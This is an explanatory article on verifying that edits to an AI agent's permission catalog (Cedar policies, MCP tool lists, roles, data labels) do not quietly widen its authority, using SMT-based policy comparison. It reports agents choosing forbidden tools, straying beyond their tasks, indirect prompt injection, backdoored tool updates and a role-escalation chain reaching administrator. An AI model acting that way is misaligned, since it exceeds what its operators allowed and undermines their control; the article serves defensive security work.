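# Checking that changes to an AI agent's permissions do not quietly widen its authority

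## What an agent's permissions consist of, and how an edit can widen them

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model decides what to do next and acts by calling tools, which are functions in other programs that look up an order, send a message or move money. What an agent may do depends partly on the model, but much of it depends on a permission catalog outside the model. The catalog consists of the tools the agent can call and the policies, roles and data that determine which calls go through. People edit these catalogs constantly, because shops add products, staff change jobs and vendors update their tools. Some of those edits let the agent do something it could not do before, and this is not always obvious from the edit. Access control, a branch of computer security, has long dealt with who may do what to which resource. Agents complicate it because they choose how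 to reach a goal and may use a newly permitted route that no employee would have thought to try.

*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post on the security blog of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes an online retailer's customer-service agent that reads customers' messages, issues refunds and applies bulk discounts. Without controls, the agent could refund more than the shop's limit, discount products that the shop excludes from offers, or look up one customer's data during another customer's session. The model has no direct access to the shop's accounts. It can only produce a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments (refund, order 1182, $300), and ordinary software carries out the call. Designers place the limits between the model's call and its execution. In AWS's product, a gateway sits at that point, and every call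 passes through a policy engine, a program that checks the call against a set of rules, called a policy, and returns allow or deny.

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP server offers tools, and a host, the application that contains the agent, runs clients that connect to servers. When a client sends the message tools/list, the server replies with the name, description and argument schema of each tool it currently offers. The client calls a tool by sending tools/call with the tool's name and arguments. The current specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026) allows the list to change over time. It also requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, the optional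 notes on how it behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Model Context Protocol cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level, according to the project's site, and its architecture page makes the host responsible for security policy and user consent. Since July, calls over HTTP have also carried the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorize a call without reading its body. A gateway that reads only the headers can distinguish a refund from a discount, but it can't distinguish a $50 refund from a $5,000 one unless the server's developer has put the amount in a header too. This limit matters more as agents increasingly use tools that take actions instead of only reading data. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 public tools, which found that tools that modify the outside world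 rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Why the limits sit outside the model

Telling the refund agent in its instructions never to refund more than $500 would be the easiest way to limit it, but not a reliable one. The model receives those instructions, the customer's message and every record it looks up as a single stream of tokens, and has no dependable way to separate commands from data. Attackers exploit this with indirect prompt injection, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in a report on a public attack competition, describe as adversarial instructions inside external content that the agent processes. A product review could contain such instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends deterministic safeguards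 that are not language models.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested how well instructions can substitute for enforcement. Three models faced 200 tasks in which the most relevant tool was one the agent was not allowed to use. With no guidance, the models picked a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. A prompt that named every allowed tool and prohibited the rest reduced this to between 4.0% and 37.0%, depending on the model. A proxy that removed the forbidden tools from the list and checked each call again reduced it to zero, as its design guarantees. In one task, the user of an analytics agent claimed to be the chief financial officer and demanded an urgent $5,000 refund, and Claude Haiku 4.5 selected the refund tool. The percentages probably overstate the problem for a current system, because the models were small or are now old and the main test forced them to choose a tool.

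Newer models resist prompt injection far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures for its Opus 5 model, which show no successful attack on a browser agent in 129 test scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 are still worse for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content than for attacks typed into the chat. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) still sees a case for an outside check. Commenting on 6,000 failed injection attempts, he pointed out that they don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail, and he still advises against deploying a system in which one success could do irreversible damage.

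Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, point out that an agent can exceed its task even if its model is immune to prompt injection, because its credential usually allows much more than the task requires and it can stray while honestly pursuing the task. They ran four models against mock business systems in 3,621 trials and counted a failure whenever protected data reached the model or its answer, or a forbidden action completed. In the main comparison, a boundary outside the model cut failures from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of tasks that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, but completions that were both useful and safe rose by 21.8 percentage points in the weighted analysis.

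Instructions are even weaker when the harm lies in what the model reads. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) passed trade documents with confidential fields, such as the consignee's name, through a tool gateway. The protected values appeared in the text bound for the model in all 105 cases when only the prompt stated the duty to anonymize, and in none when the gateway masked the fields. The values got through because a prompt does not act on data in transit; this part of the test ran no model, so the result does not measure disobedience. The gateway also let the value through in all seven detectable cases where it was outside a named field, for instance in free text.

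A policy engine outside the model gives the same request the same answer, whatever the model has just read. If somebody edits the policy to allow a $5,000 refund, the engine will allow that refund just as consistently. Much of the risk has therefore moved from the model to whoever edits the rules.

### Requests, permissions and widening

A request is one attempted action. AWS writes its agent policies in Cedar, an open-source policy language, and a Cedar request has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource it concerns, and the context, which includes the tool's arguments. Some of this information is more trustworthy than the rest. At the retailer, the customer's tier comes from a signed login token that the model cannot alter, while the order quantity and product types come from the model's tool call. The engine can enforce limits on the values the model supplies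 but cannot verify that they are true.

A permission is a request that the policy allows. An agent's authority is everything it can bring about with its permissions, including by combining them or obtaining new ones. If the policy limits each refund to $500, it allows each of two $400 refunds on one order, so the agent has the authority to refund $800. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), draws a similar distinction and also separates whether a tool is available from whether the agent is authorized to use it. AWS's gateway omits from the tool list any tool the policy would always refuse, which makes the model somewhat less likely to try it. But Millstone and colleagues insist that a hidden tool that remains callable still needs a check when it is called.

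The retailer's policy, much simplified from AWS's examples, might have three rules:

```
permit  refund    when amount < 500
permit  discount  when quantity >= 50, unless the product is a limited edition
forbid  refund    when the order is more than 90 days old
```

The engine applies such rules in the order given in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. It first refuses the request if any forbid rule matches, even if a permit rule also matches. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one permit rule matches and refuses it if none does, a convention called default deny. A $300 refund on a ten-day-old order goes through. The same refund on a 120-day-old order fails on the third rule, and a request to change the customer's address fails because no rule permits it.

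Write Allow(P) for the set of requests that policy P allows. With these conventions,

Allow(P) = (requests that some permit rule matches) − (requests that some forbid rule matches).

The direction of many edits follows from this formula. Adding a permit rule can enlarge the set or leave it unchanged, and so can deleting a forbid rule, even though forbid rules never grant anything. The effect of adding a condition depends on where it is added. In the "when" part of a permit rule, "and also X" makes the rule match fewer requests, so the agent can do less. In the "unless" part of a permit rule, it narrows the exception, and in the "when" part of a forbid rule, it narrows the prohibition, so in both cases the agent can do more. In the "unless" part of a forbid rule, it exempts fewer requests from the prohibition, so the agent can do less.

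A change widens permissions if Allow(new) contains at least one request that Allow(old) does not. In AWS's example, someone edits the discount rule so that the exception for limited editions applies only to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition units, which got no discount under the old policy, now gets one. The edit still looks like a restriction in a text diff, which compares the wording of the two versions, because it adds a condition. The 73-unit order is a witness, meaning a concrete request on which the two versions differ. A program called an SMT solver can search for witnesses across all possible requests without trying them one at a time.

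Under this definition, an edit that allows any new call is a widening, however many other calls it removes. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a system that controls agents' tool calls, defines an expansion as an update whose set of allowed calls is strictly larger than before, and a narrowing as one in which every call now allowed was allowed already. An edit that adds some calls and removes others fits neither description. Suppose the retailer replaces "refunds under $500" with "refunds under $1,000, platinum customers only". Most customers lose by it, and a reviewer could fairly call the new rule stricter, but the edit is a widening because it allows an $800 refund to a platinum customer, which the old rule did not.

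### Five places where an edit can widen access

All the edits described so far change the rules themselves, but an agent's access also depends on things the rules refer to or implicitly rely on.

| Place of the edit | Example at the retailer | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | An editor limits the limited-edition exception to orders over 200 units | A discount on 73 limited-edition units |
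| Tool list | The payments server adds a store-credit tool, and an existing rule permits every tool | Issuing store credit |
| Tool code behind an unchanged description | The vendor rewrites the refund tool so that it also sends the customer's record elsewhere | A data leak with each ordinary refund |
| Role or credential assignment | An administrator gives a departed supervisor's user name to a trainee | Supervisor-sized refunds in the trainee's sessions |
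| Data labels | The stock team takes the "limited edition" label off a product | A bulk discount on that product |

Only the policy-text edit changes the wording of a rule. Adding a tool, an assignment or a label leaves the policy file unchanged, so the comparison can catch these changes only if P stands for the policy together with the tool list, assignments and labels in force at the time.

Default deny gives some protection against newly added tools, provided the rules name specific tools. A Cedar rule that specifies no action matches every action, so it also covers tools added after it was written. Hosts without a policy engine are more exposed. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposed security extension to MCP, notes that the typical host shows the model every tool a server lists, so admitting the server amounts to admitting any tool it adds later.

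Unlike the other edits, a change to a tool's code can widen an agent's authority without changing Allow(P). The policy still allows a $300 refund, but issuing that refund now has a further effect. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, includes this pattern, in which an update adds a backdoor to a server's code and leaves the tool's interface unchanged. Comparing policies cannot reveal the change, so a defense has to examine the tool.

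Cedar's documentation warns that reusing a name can give someone unintended permissions. If a user called jane leaves and the company later gives the name to someone else, the new user gets everything the old rules grant to jane, because the rules identify both people by the same name. Giving each user an identifier that is never reused prevents this. Similarly, Lee and Lee found that reclassifying a data field could change what a policy allowed, even though the policy's text stayed the same.

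### Approved and quiet widening

A widening can be correct. The refund example in AWS's documentation starts from the requirement that a user named John may refund $500 or less, then gives a rule that allows only amounts below $500. Changing "<" to "<=" would widen the policy to include refunds of exactly $500, as the requirement intends. A widening is approved if someone entitled to decide has understood and accepted it, and quiet if no such person has. The editor may have misread the effect of an "unless", the approver may have mistaken a relabeled product for a spelling correction, or no one may have looked because no policy file changed. An attacker's deliberate edit is also quiet if the person who approves it does not see what it allows.

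Shi and colleagues build the distinction into their system, where a model proposes changes to the policy while the agent works. Narrowings take effect automatically, and expansions wait for approval. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, only 6% of updates needed approval, which suggests that asking about every expansion need not overwhelm the person reviewing them. Operators can also set the approver to accept all expansions automatically, in which case the solver still identifies each one but no person reviews it.

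For longer-lived permissions, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* notes that agent roles accumulate permissions over time. It recommends an immediate alert whenever an agent's permissions change, and periodic reviews that include asking whether recent policy changes were expected. The alert helps catch edits that nobody knew about, but it does not by itself show whether an edit allows more or less, so the team still has to check each one.

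A check on changes has to ensure that no widening passes unnoticed. It must produce a witness whenever one exists and show it to someone who can refuse the change, preferably before publication, which puts a drafted policy into force. The check doesn't have to judge the policy itself, so whether $500 refunds are good business is for the retailer to decide.

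## How a solver proves that a new policy allows nothing more than the old one

The simplest way to compare two versions of a policy is to send both the same few hundred requests and see whether the decisions differ. This catches obvious mistakes but can miss differences in requests that weren't tested, and there are too many possible requests to test them all. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues) counts 10¹² possible AWS account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible IPv6 addresses, and one cloud policy can depend on both. Semantic comparison avoids testing requests one by one. It turns each version into a logical formula, and an SMT solver searches for a request that satisfies the new formula but not the old one. The solver works with conditions such as "amount < 500" instead of individual amounts, so it can rule out a whole range of requests in one step.

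### From two policies to one search

The translation restates the set of allowed requests in logical terms. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", a policy P becomes

```
Allow(P) = (permit 1 ∨ permit 2 ∨ ...) ∧ ¬(forbid 1 ∨ forbid 2 ∨ ...)
```

Each rule is in turn a formula about the parts of a request. For the retailer's refund tool, the simplified policy comes down to

```
(amount < 500) ∧ ¬(order age > 90 days)
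```

To look for a widening, the comparison tool gives the solver the formula

```
Allow(new) ∧ ¬Allow(old)
```

A solution assigns a value to every variable (user, tool, amount and date), so it is a complete request and therefore a witness. If the solver reports that the formula has no solution, it has shown that every possible assignment leads to a contradiction, which proves that the edit widens nothing. This is a much stronger result than a search that ran for a while without finding a witness.

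Swapping the two versions makes the solver search for requests that the old policy allowed and the new one denies. Together, the two searches classify every edit as one of the four outcomes that AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* defines.

| Outcome | Requests only the new policy allows | Requests only the old policy allows |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | none | none |
| More permissive | at least one | none |
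| Less permissive | none | at least one |
| Incomparable | at least one | at least one |

A check against widening has to stop "incomparable" edits as well as "more permissive" ones. The retailer's edit, which allows larger refunds but only for platinum customers, is incomparable, so a check that stops only "more permissive" edits would let it through.

The search for requests that only the old policy allows matters when an edit should change nothing. In an AWS example, a photo-sharing service has a rule that lets people view their own photos and any public PNG or JPEG file. A developer splits the rule into three for readability: one permit for owners, one permit for image files, and a forbid on private files. The comparison reports "less permissive" because the forbid also blocks owners from viewing their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition from the forbid into an "unless" clause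 on the image permit makes the two versions equivalent.

### The discount edit, step by step

AWS's edit to the discount rule, which limits the exception for limited editions to orders of more than 200 units, shows the search at work. Write q for the quantity and L for "the order contains a limited edition". The two versions are

```
old:  q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L
new:  q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)
```

Putting the two versions into the widening formula and moving each "not" inward gives

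```
q ≥ 50  ∧  (¬L ∨ q ≤ 200)  ∧  (q < 50 ∨ L)
```

All three brackets must hold. Since q is at least 50, the last bracket can hold only if L is true, and the middle bracket then requires q ≤ 200. The witnesses are therefore limited-edition orders of any quantity from 50 to 200 units, including AWS's 73.

The opposite search asks for an order that the old version allows and the new one refuses:

```
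q ≥ 50  ∧  ¬L  ∧  (q < 50 ∨ (L ∧ q > 200))
```

Neither alternative in the last bracket can hold, because one contradicts q ≥ 50 and the other contradicts ¬L. So the agent has lost no permissions, and the edit is "more permissive". A table confirms this, and it covers every case because each version gives the same decision for all quantities within a row.

| Quantity | Limited edition? | Old | New |
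|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | no | refuse | refuse |
| Under 50 | yes | refuse | refuse |
| 50 to 200 | no | allow | allow |
| 50 to 200 | yes | refuse | **allow** |
| Over 200 | no | allow | allow |
| Over 200 | yes | refuse | refuse |

A person could draw up this table by hand for two conditions, but each further independent yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows, so a solver becomes more useful as conditions are added. AWS's tool reports one result for each combination of user type, action and resource type. For this edit, it prints "equivalent" for refunds and "more permissive" for bulk discounts, so a reviewer at least learns which of the agent's tools to look at.

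### Margrave and the teaching assistants

The idea predates AI agents by two decades. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, a tool for policies in XACML, a standard language for access rules. Margrave used decision diagrams, whereas later tools use SMT solvers. A decision diagram is a branching chart of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the role faculty?" and "is the action assign?". Every path ends in permit, deny or not applicable. The diagram stores repeated parts only once and leaves out questions that don't affect the result, which usually keeps it small.

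Margrave compares two versions of a policy by traversing both diagrams together and labeling each endpoint with a pair of decisions, such as "not applicable before, permit now". The result covers every difference between the versions, whereas a solver returns one example at a time.

Their main example is a university's policy on grades. Faculty may assign and view both internal and external grades, and students may receive external ones. The university then adds teaching assistants, who should handle only internal grades, but the new policy mistakenly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave's comparison of the two policies lists eight kinds of request that are newly permitted. Brown University's *The impact of adding TAs* prints all eight, in which an assistant, who may or may not also have the student role, views or assigns internal or external grades. The four that involve external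 grades should not have been permitted.

A reviewer who knows what the edit was for can spot the four wrong lines in a list of eight, without anyone having first written down that assistants must not touch external grades. The reviewer can also write a rule about the edit itself, and Brown University gives the query for "this change must not affect external grades". Such a rule is often easier to state than one about the whole policy, which may allow access to those grades in many legitimate ways.

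Margrave was fast enough to use while editing a policy. On the policy of a real conference-management program, with 50 yes-or-no variables, it took about two seconds to load it and 2 milliseconds to compute a comparison. But Margrave gave each attribute value its own yes-or-no variable and left out complex conditions and different data types, so it could not handle a rule like "refunds under $500". The size of a diagram also grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case.

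### Zelkova and the trouble with wildcards

Cloud policies use text patterns, numbers and network addresses, and SMT solvers can reason about all of these. In 2018, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues at AWS described Zelkova, which applies such solvers to AWS's own policy language, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Their example is a folder of course files. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova proves that Y allows everything X allows. X does not allow everything Y allows, because Y also lets a student open the class roster and a stranger open the exam. Someone skimming the two could easily take Y for the stricter policy, because only Y contains a prohibition.

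Much of the difficulty comes from the wildcard `*`, which stands for any run of characters. Zelkova translates a pattern like `cs2*/Exam*` into simple conditions, such as that the name starts with "cs2" and contains "/Exam". Such conditions can accept names that the pattern doesn't match. For example, "abc" starts with "ab" and ends with "bc", but the pattern `ab*bc` needs two separate b's, so Zelkova has to exclude "abc" explicitly. For patterns with more than two wildcards, it switches to regular expressions, a richer notation for text patterns.

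The wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves all such problems quickly, but real policies are rarely that hard. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected policy questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs three solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. AWS wrote one of the three because the other two could not determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b` (none does). Those two could also fail to finish after a small change in how the engineers wrote the formula.

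Zelkova returns a fifth answer, "unknown", when a policy contains something it cannot handle or when every solver runs out of time. A permission check has to block the edit when the answer is "unknown". Otherwise an editor could get wider permissions past the check by making the policy too complicated to analyze.

Backes and colleagues also show that a small edit can be dangerous. One of their example policies lets anyone put a message in a queue if the message comes from a named source. Adding the prefix `ForAllValues` to that condition, which a text diff would show as one added word, changes its meaning to "if the message states a source, it must be the named one". A message that states no source now passes, so anyone can put messages in the queue.

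The same search can compare a new policy with an upper limit instead of the previous version. Zelkova's users can write that limit as a policy and check that a new version stays within it. For example, the limit might be "only the university's own network may read these files", with everything unrelated left open. This also guards against people approving a series of small widenings without noticing their combined effect.

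Zelkova now runs about a billion times a day, according to *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026), and AWS offers the comparison to customers as a check named CheckNoNewAccess. Torlak also notes that Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete, a distinction that is easier to explain with Cedar's design.

### What Cedar's restrictions buy

Zelkova's engineers had to take the cloud policy language as they found it. The designers of Cedar, the language in which AWS writes its agent policies, could choose what to leave out. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, restricted the language so that its translation into solver formulas would be decidable, sound and complete. Applied to a check for widening, the terms have these meanings:

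- **Decidable**: a method exists that always ends with a definite answer. The language itself never forces an "unknown", although a particular search may still take longer than anyone is willing to wait.
- **Sound**: if the analysis reports no newly allowed request, there is none. Without soundness, a quiet widening could pass with a certificate.
- **Complete**: if the analysis reports a newly allowed request, the new version really would allow it and the old one really would refuse it. Without completeness, reviewers get false alarms.

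Losing completeness is in theory the less dangerous failure, but reviewers who keep receiving impossible witnesses are likely to start ignoring them.

Groups make it hard to avoid both false alarms and undecided results. In Cedar, a user can belong to a team, which can belong to another team, but membership can't be circular. A solver without that rule might return a witness in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. This is a false alarm, because no real company directory could contain such a loop. Adding the statement "for every team, the team is not its own ancestor" would rule it out, but statements that begin with "for every" take the formula outside the class that a solver is certain to decide, so the solver may time out or return "unknown".

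Any given policy can depend on only a limited number of users, teams and resources. Cutler and colleagues therefore collect the expressions in the policy that refer to them and add the no-circles condition for those expressions alone. The formula then contains a finite list of conditions instead of a general "for every" statement.

A solver's solution can still contain a cycle among teams that the policy never mentions, and it describes infinitely many possible teams, while a real directory has finitely many. Torlak's SymCert turns such a solution into a usable witness. It keeps the solver's values for everything the policy uses, gives all other entities no parents, and then reduces the result to a finite set of data. Torlak proved in Lean, a system for machine-checked proofs, that the resulting witness is always genuine. The proofs are about 21,700 lines long, nearly ten times the length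 of the code they cover, and took about 505 hours. After that, modeling and proving five analyses, including the test for whether one policy allows everything another does, took one working day.

The comparison is quick on the published examples. Cutler and colleagues measured an average of 75 milliseconds to translate and solve a question about three sample applications. Torlak tested a demonstration tool on eight sample applications. The median search took under 20 milliseconds to set up and under 40 to solve, and the tool found possible authoring mistakes in three of the eight. The largest of those eight has only 15 rules, so these figures are weak evidence of how long the comparison would take for a company with thousands.

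Cedar's command-line tool can compare two policies with the tests "equivalent", "implies" and "disjoint". The "implies" test detects widening when the new policy is given first, because it then checks that the old policy allowed everything the new one allows. If the order is reversed, the test checks for lost permissions instead and passes every edit that only adds access.

Cedar's guarantees require limits on what its policies can express. It has no general loops and only simple text matching. Rego, a popular open-source policy language, allows far more general rules, but Cutler and colleagues note that it descends from a language in which no program can decide equivalence in all cases. Most of them worked at Amazon, and their comparison favors their own design, but the undecidability result holds regardless. A team that writes its agents' rules in Rego can still test them, and may be able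 to analyze a restricted subset, but it cannot expect a proof for every edit.

### How much wider, and for whom

"More permissive" is enough for a gate that blocks edits, but it gives little information to a person deciding whether to approve them. The result is the same whether the discount exception shrinks by one unit or disappears. A witness makes the change concrete, but it may be an unusual example of what the edit does. A reviewer who sees 73 limited-edition units cannot tell from this alone where the range begins and ends, or which customers benefit.

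One remedy is to count the requests that one policy allows and the other refuses. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) measures relative permissiveness this way, in each direction, with a program that counts a formula's solutions. For the discount edit, the count is 151 if we look only at quantities, one for each whole number from 50 to 200. If the editor had deleted the exception altogether, the count would have been about nine quintillion, because Cedar's whole numbers go that high. Nearly all of these are orders that no customer will ever place. A raw count also gives permission to read a product description the same weight as permission to empty the company's account, so the count needs to be in a unit that matters to someone.

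*Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) measures how open a cloud storage policy is by the number of internet addresses from which at least one request succeeds. AWS treats a policy as public if that number exceeds 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, the size of the largest single block that one organization typically owns. Ordinary SMT solvers do not count solutions, so the AWS team sorts addresses into classes whose members the policy treats alike, uses the solver to test one address from each class, and adds up the sizes of the classes that are allowed access. In the paper's example, a policy admits Alice from one range of addresses and Bob from another, then blocks half of Alice's. This produces three classes, with 16.8 million addresses blocked, 16.8 million open to Alice and 33.6 million open to Bob. The policy is public because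 about 50 million addresses are open in total. On 700,000 real policies, the check took under three seconds in 99.999% of cases. AWS applies it to one policy at a time, but the same sorting would work on the difference between two versions.

Other methods describe the access in words. The algorithm of Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, which powers an AWS service called IAM Access Analyzer, summarizes who has access in a short list of findings. Their example policy allows requests from network A, from network B and from organization 2, but denies requests from network B unless they come from organization 1. The algorithm starts with the finding "anyone" and keeps splitting it into narrower findings as long as these still cover all the access. It ends with three: anyone on network A, anyone in organization 2, and members of organization 1 on network B. Every allowed request falls under at least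 one finding, so a reviewer who accepts all three can accept the policy. On 165 of the more complicated policies in use at AWS, each finding took less than half a second to compute, with one exception.

Comparing the findings before and after an edit, instead of the policies themselves, can miss a widening. The finding "Anyone in organization 2" slightly overstates the access, because the policy denies members of organization 2 who connect through network B. If an editor exempts those members from the denial, they gain access, but the algorithm returns the same three findings.

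*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents PolicySummarizer, a tool that computes an exact pattern for the requests that one version of a policy allows and the other does not. Such patterns are often unreadable, so a language model rewrites them in a simpler form. The tool then measures how closely the simple pattern agrees with the exact one, and uses the exact one if the agreement is below a threshold that the user sets. In a user study, accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change rose from 39% to 93%.

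That is a large gain, and it suggests that much of the difficulty in reviewing an edit comes from how a tool presents the change. But a summary that passes the threshold can still be slightly wrong. Average agreement was 0.97 in one direction of comparison and 0.89 in the other, so a summary can omit a newly allowed request. The exact comparison should therefore decide whether an edit needs approval, and the summary should help the approver understand the edit.

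Letting a language model make the comparison would be a mistake, judging by tests that Vatsa and colleagues ran. They gave reasoning models a policy and 20 requests, half of them allowed, and the models correctly predicted whether a request would be allowed only 59% to 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models surely do better, but even perfect predictions about 20 requests would not show how the policy treats any others.

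### What the proof takes for granted

A proof about formulas applies to the policy only if the policy was translated into them correctly. Torlak's work mostly establishes this for Cedar, and the proofs caught subtle bugs in how the translation simplified formulas and handled errors. The proofs still assume that the solver is correct. The version AWS runs in production is also a separate program in another language, which AWS tests daily against the proved one.

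Cedar's published theorems cover only complete data, in which every user, order or group that a rule or request refers to has a record. Suppose the old rule permits a refund when the amount is under $500 and the order's record carries no fraud flag. A developer splits this into two rules, one that permits refunds under $500 and one that forbids refunds on flagged orders. On complete data the two versions are equivalent, and the tool will report that they are. Now suppose a fault in the shop's software leaves out the order's record. The old rule fails with an error, so it does not match and the engine refuses the refund. In the new version, the permit rule matches but the forbid rule fails with an error. Cedar counts only rules that evaluate to true, so it ignores the forbid rule and allows the refund.

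The solver also searches over all data that fits the policy's schema, which lists the types of users, actions and resources that exist. A result of "no widening" therefore holds whatever roles people have and whatever labels products carry. A witness may involve a role that nobody at the company currently holds, but it is still worth checking because somebody may hold that role later.

However, the comparison does not detect a change in the data itself, such as the removal of a "limited edition" label, because the tool always checks the old and new rules against the same data.

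Tools raise the same problem, because AWS's comparison command takes two policies but only one schema. In Cutler and colleagues' model of a code-hosting site, one rule permits any action in the list "write, triage". A developer replaces it with two rules, one permitting exactly "write" and the other exactly "triage", and the comparison proves the versions equivalent. Then somebody adds a new action to the schema and files it under "write". The original rule covers the new action, because Cedar's "in" extends to everything filed under a listed action, but the replacement rules do not, so the two versions are no longer equivalent. This matters for agents because AWS generates the schema from the descriptions of the tools that a server offers. A team that compares policies has to rerun the comparison whenever the tool list changes, even if nobody has edited a rule.

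Finally, the formula describes one request and one policy, so it does not cover what an agent can achieve by repeating an allowed request, as with the two $400 refunds, or a second policy elsewhere in the company that permits what this one refuses.

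## Authority that arises from several policies or several steps

Companies usually spread their rules over several policies, and an agent rarely makes only one request. The agent's authority can therefore grow through an edit that looks harmless when a team compares one policy with its earlier version, or through an edit to a policy that nobody thought to compare.

### When two policies decide one request

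AWS customers can attach one policy to a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on, and another to a resource such as a bucket, which stores files. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) works through a request that involves both kinds of policy. The request is made under a role called Ace in account 111, to read a file from a bucket called Photo in account 222. Suppose the retailer's agent runs as Ace and the bucket holds a supplier's product photos.

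| Case | Policy on Ace | Policy on the bucket | Does Ace's policy allow Ace? | Does the bucket's policy allow Ace? | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | allows account 111 | no | no | refuse |
| B | allows reading Photo | none | yes | no | refuse |
| C | allows reading Photo | allows account 111 | yes | no | **allow** |

When one account sends a request to another, both accounts must allow it. In case C, the supplier's policy trusts account 111 as a whole, and the retailer's administrator passes that access on to Ace, which is called delegation. The administrator has not delegated the access in case A and has none to delegate in case B.

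The two "yes or no" columns show the result that Zelkova, which analyzes single policies, would return for Ace from each policy alone. The bucket's policy gets a "no" even in case C because it names the account and not the role. Cases B and C therefore have the same pair of results, but AWS refuses the request in B and allows it in C. No formula for combining the two results can be right in both cases, because it gives the same answer whenever its inputs are the same. For example, "and" wrongly refuses the request in C, and "or" wrongly allows the one in B.

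The missing information is whether the bucket's policy would allow the account itself. Barnett and colleagues' tool asks that as a separate question, so for this example the decision becomes

```
(Ace's policy allows Ace)  ∧  (bucket's policy allows Ace  ∨  bucket's policy allows account 111)
```

An explicit prohibition in any of these evaluations overrides the result. Zelkova translates each part, and the tool joins the parts into one formula so that a solver can search for requests the policies allow together.

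To check an edit reliably, a team has to compare the whole set of policies before the edit with the whole set after it. Comparing policies one at a time can miss new access or report it where there is none. Suppose the retailer starts in case A and its administrator adds the policy on Ace. The supplier's policy hasn't changed, so comparing its two versions gives "equivalent", even though Ace can now read photos it couldn't read before. If the supplier has granted nothing, adding the same policy on Ace counts as "more permissive", even though Ace still can't read any photos.

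Amazon does something close to this with the limits it sets across its own organization. Before it changes them, it uses a tool to check that the new limits, combined with the policies on individual roles, don't permit access that should never exist or cut off access that applications need. The analysis is fast enough for routine use, taking at most 349 milliseconds for 99% of a million sampled questions.

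The result depends on whether the model matches AWS's real engine, whose code is not public. Barnett and colleagues tested about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and the model agreed with the engine on all of them. They also wrote a program that followed AWS's documentation. It missed two unusual cases, which a careful administrator relying on the documentation could also have missed, and AWS corrected the documentation as a result.

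### Permissions that lead to other permissions

Some permissions matter mostly because their holder can use them to obtain others. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit its own policy can give itself almost any permission. In *TAC*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and found five ways to gain permissions, which they broke down into 219 patterns.

| Way to gain permissions | Example | Patterns |
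|---|---|---|
| Request them directly | Attach a new policy to yourself | 15 |
| Act through another service | Use a deployment service to give a program a stronger role | 149 |
| Inherit them | Add yourself to a group | 6 |
| Run code as someone else | Change a program that runs under a stronger role | 42 |
| Take over credentials | Create an access key for another user | 7 |

These links form an escalation graph, in which an arrow from one role to another means that anyone who holds the first can obtain the permissions of the second. Suppose the retailer's agent runs under a role called support. Another role, reports, can change the code of a nightly sales report that runs as administrator. An editor now allows support to take on the reports role so that the agent can answer questions about sales.

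```
support  --- may take on (NEW) --->  reports  --- may change code run by --->  administrator
```

A reviewer can find everything the agent can reach by starting with its own role, adding each role that an arrow leads to from a role already in the set, and repeating until a round adds nothing.

| Round | Roles reachable before the edit | Roles reachable after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | support | support |
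| 1 | support | support, reports |
| 2 | support | support, reports, administrator |

Semantic comparison detects this edit, and its witness is a request by support to take on the reports role. But the editor intended to allow that request, so an approver would have little reason to object. A more useful witness is the whole sequence, in which the agent takes on the reports role, changes the report's code and waits for it to run that night. Giving the nightly report a role that can only read sales figures would stop the agent from gaining extra authority this way, while leaving it the access it needs.

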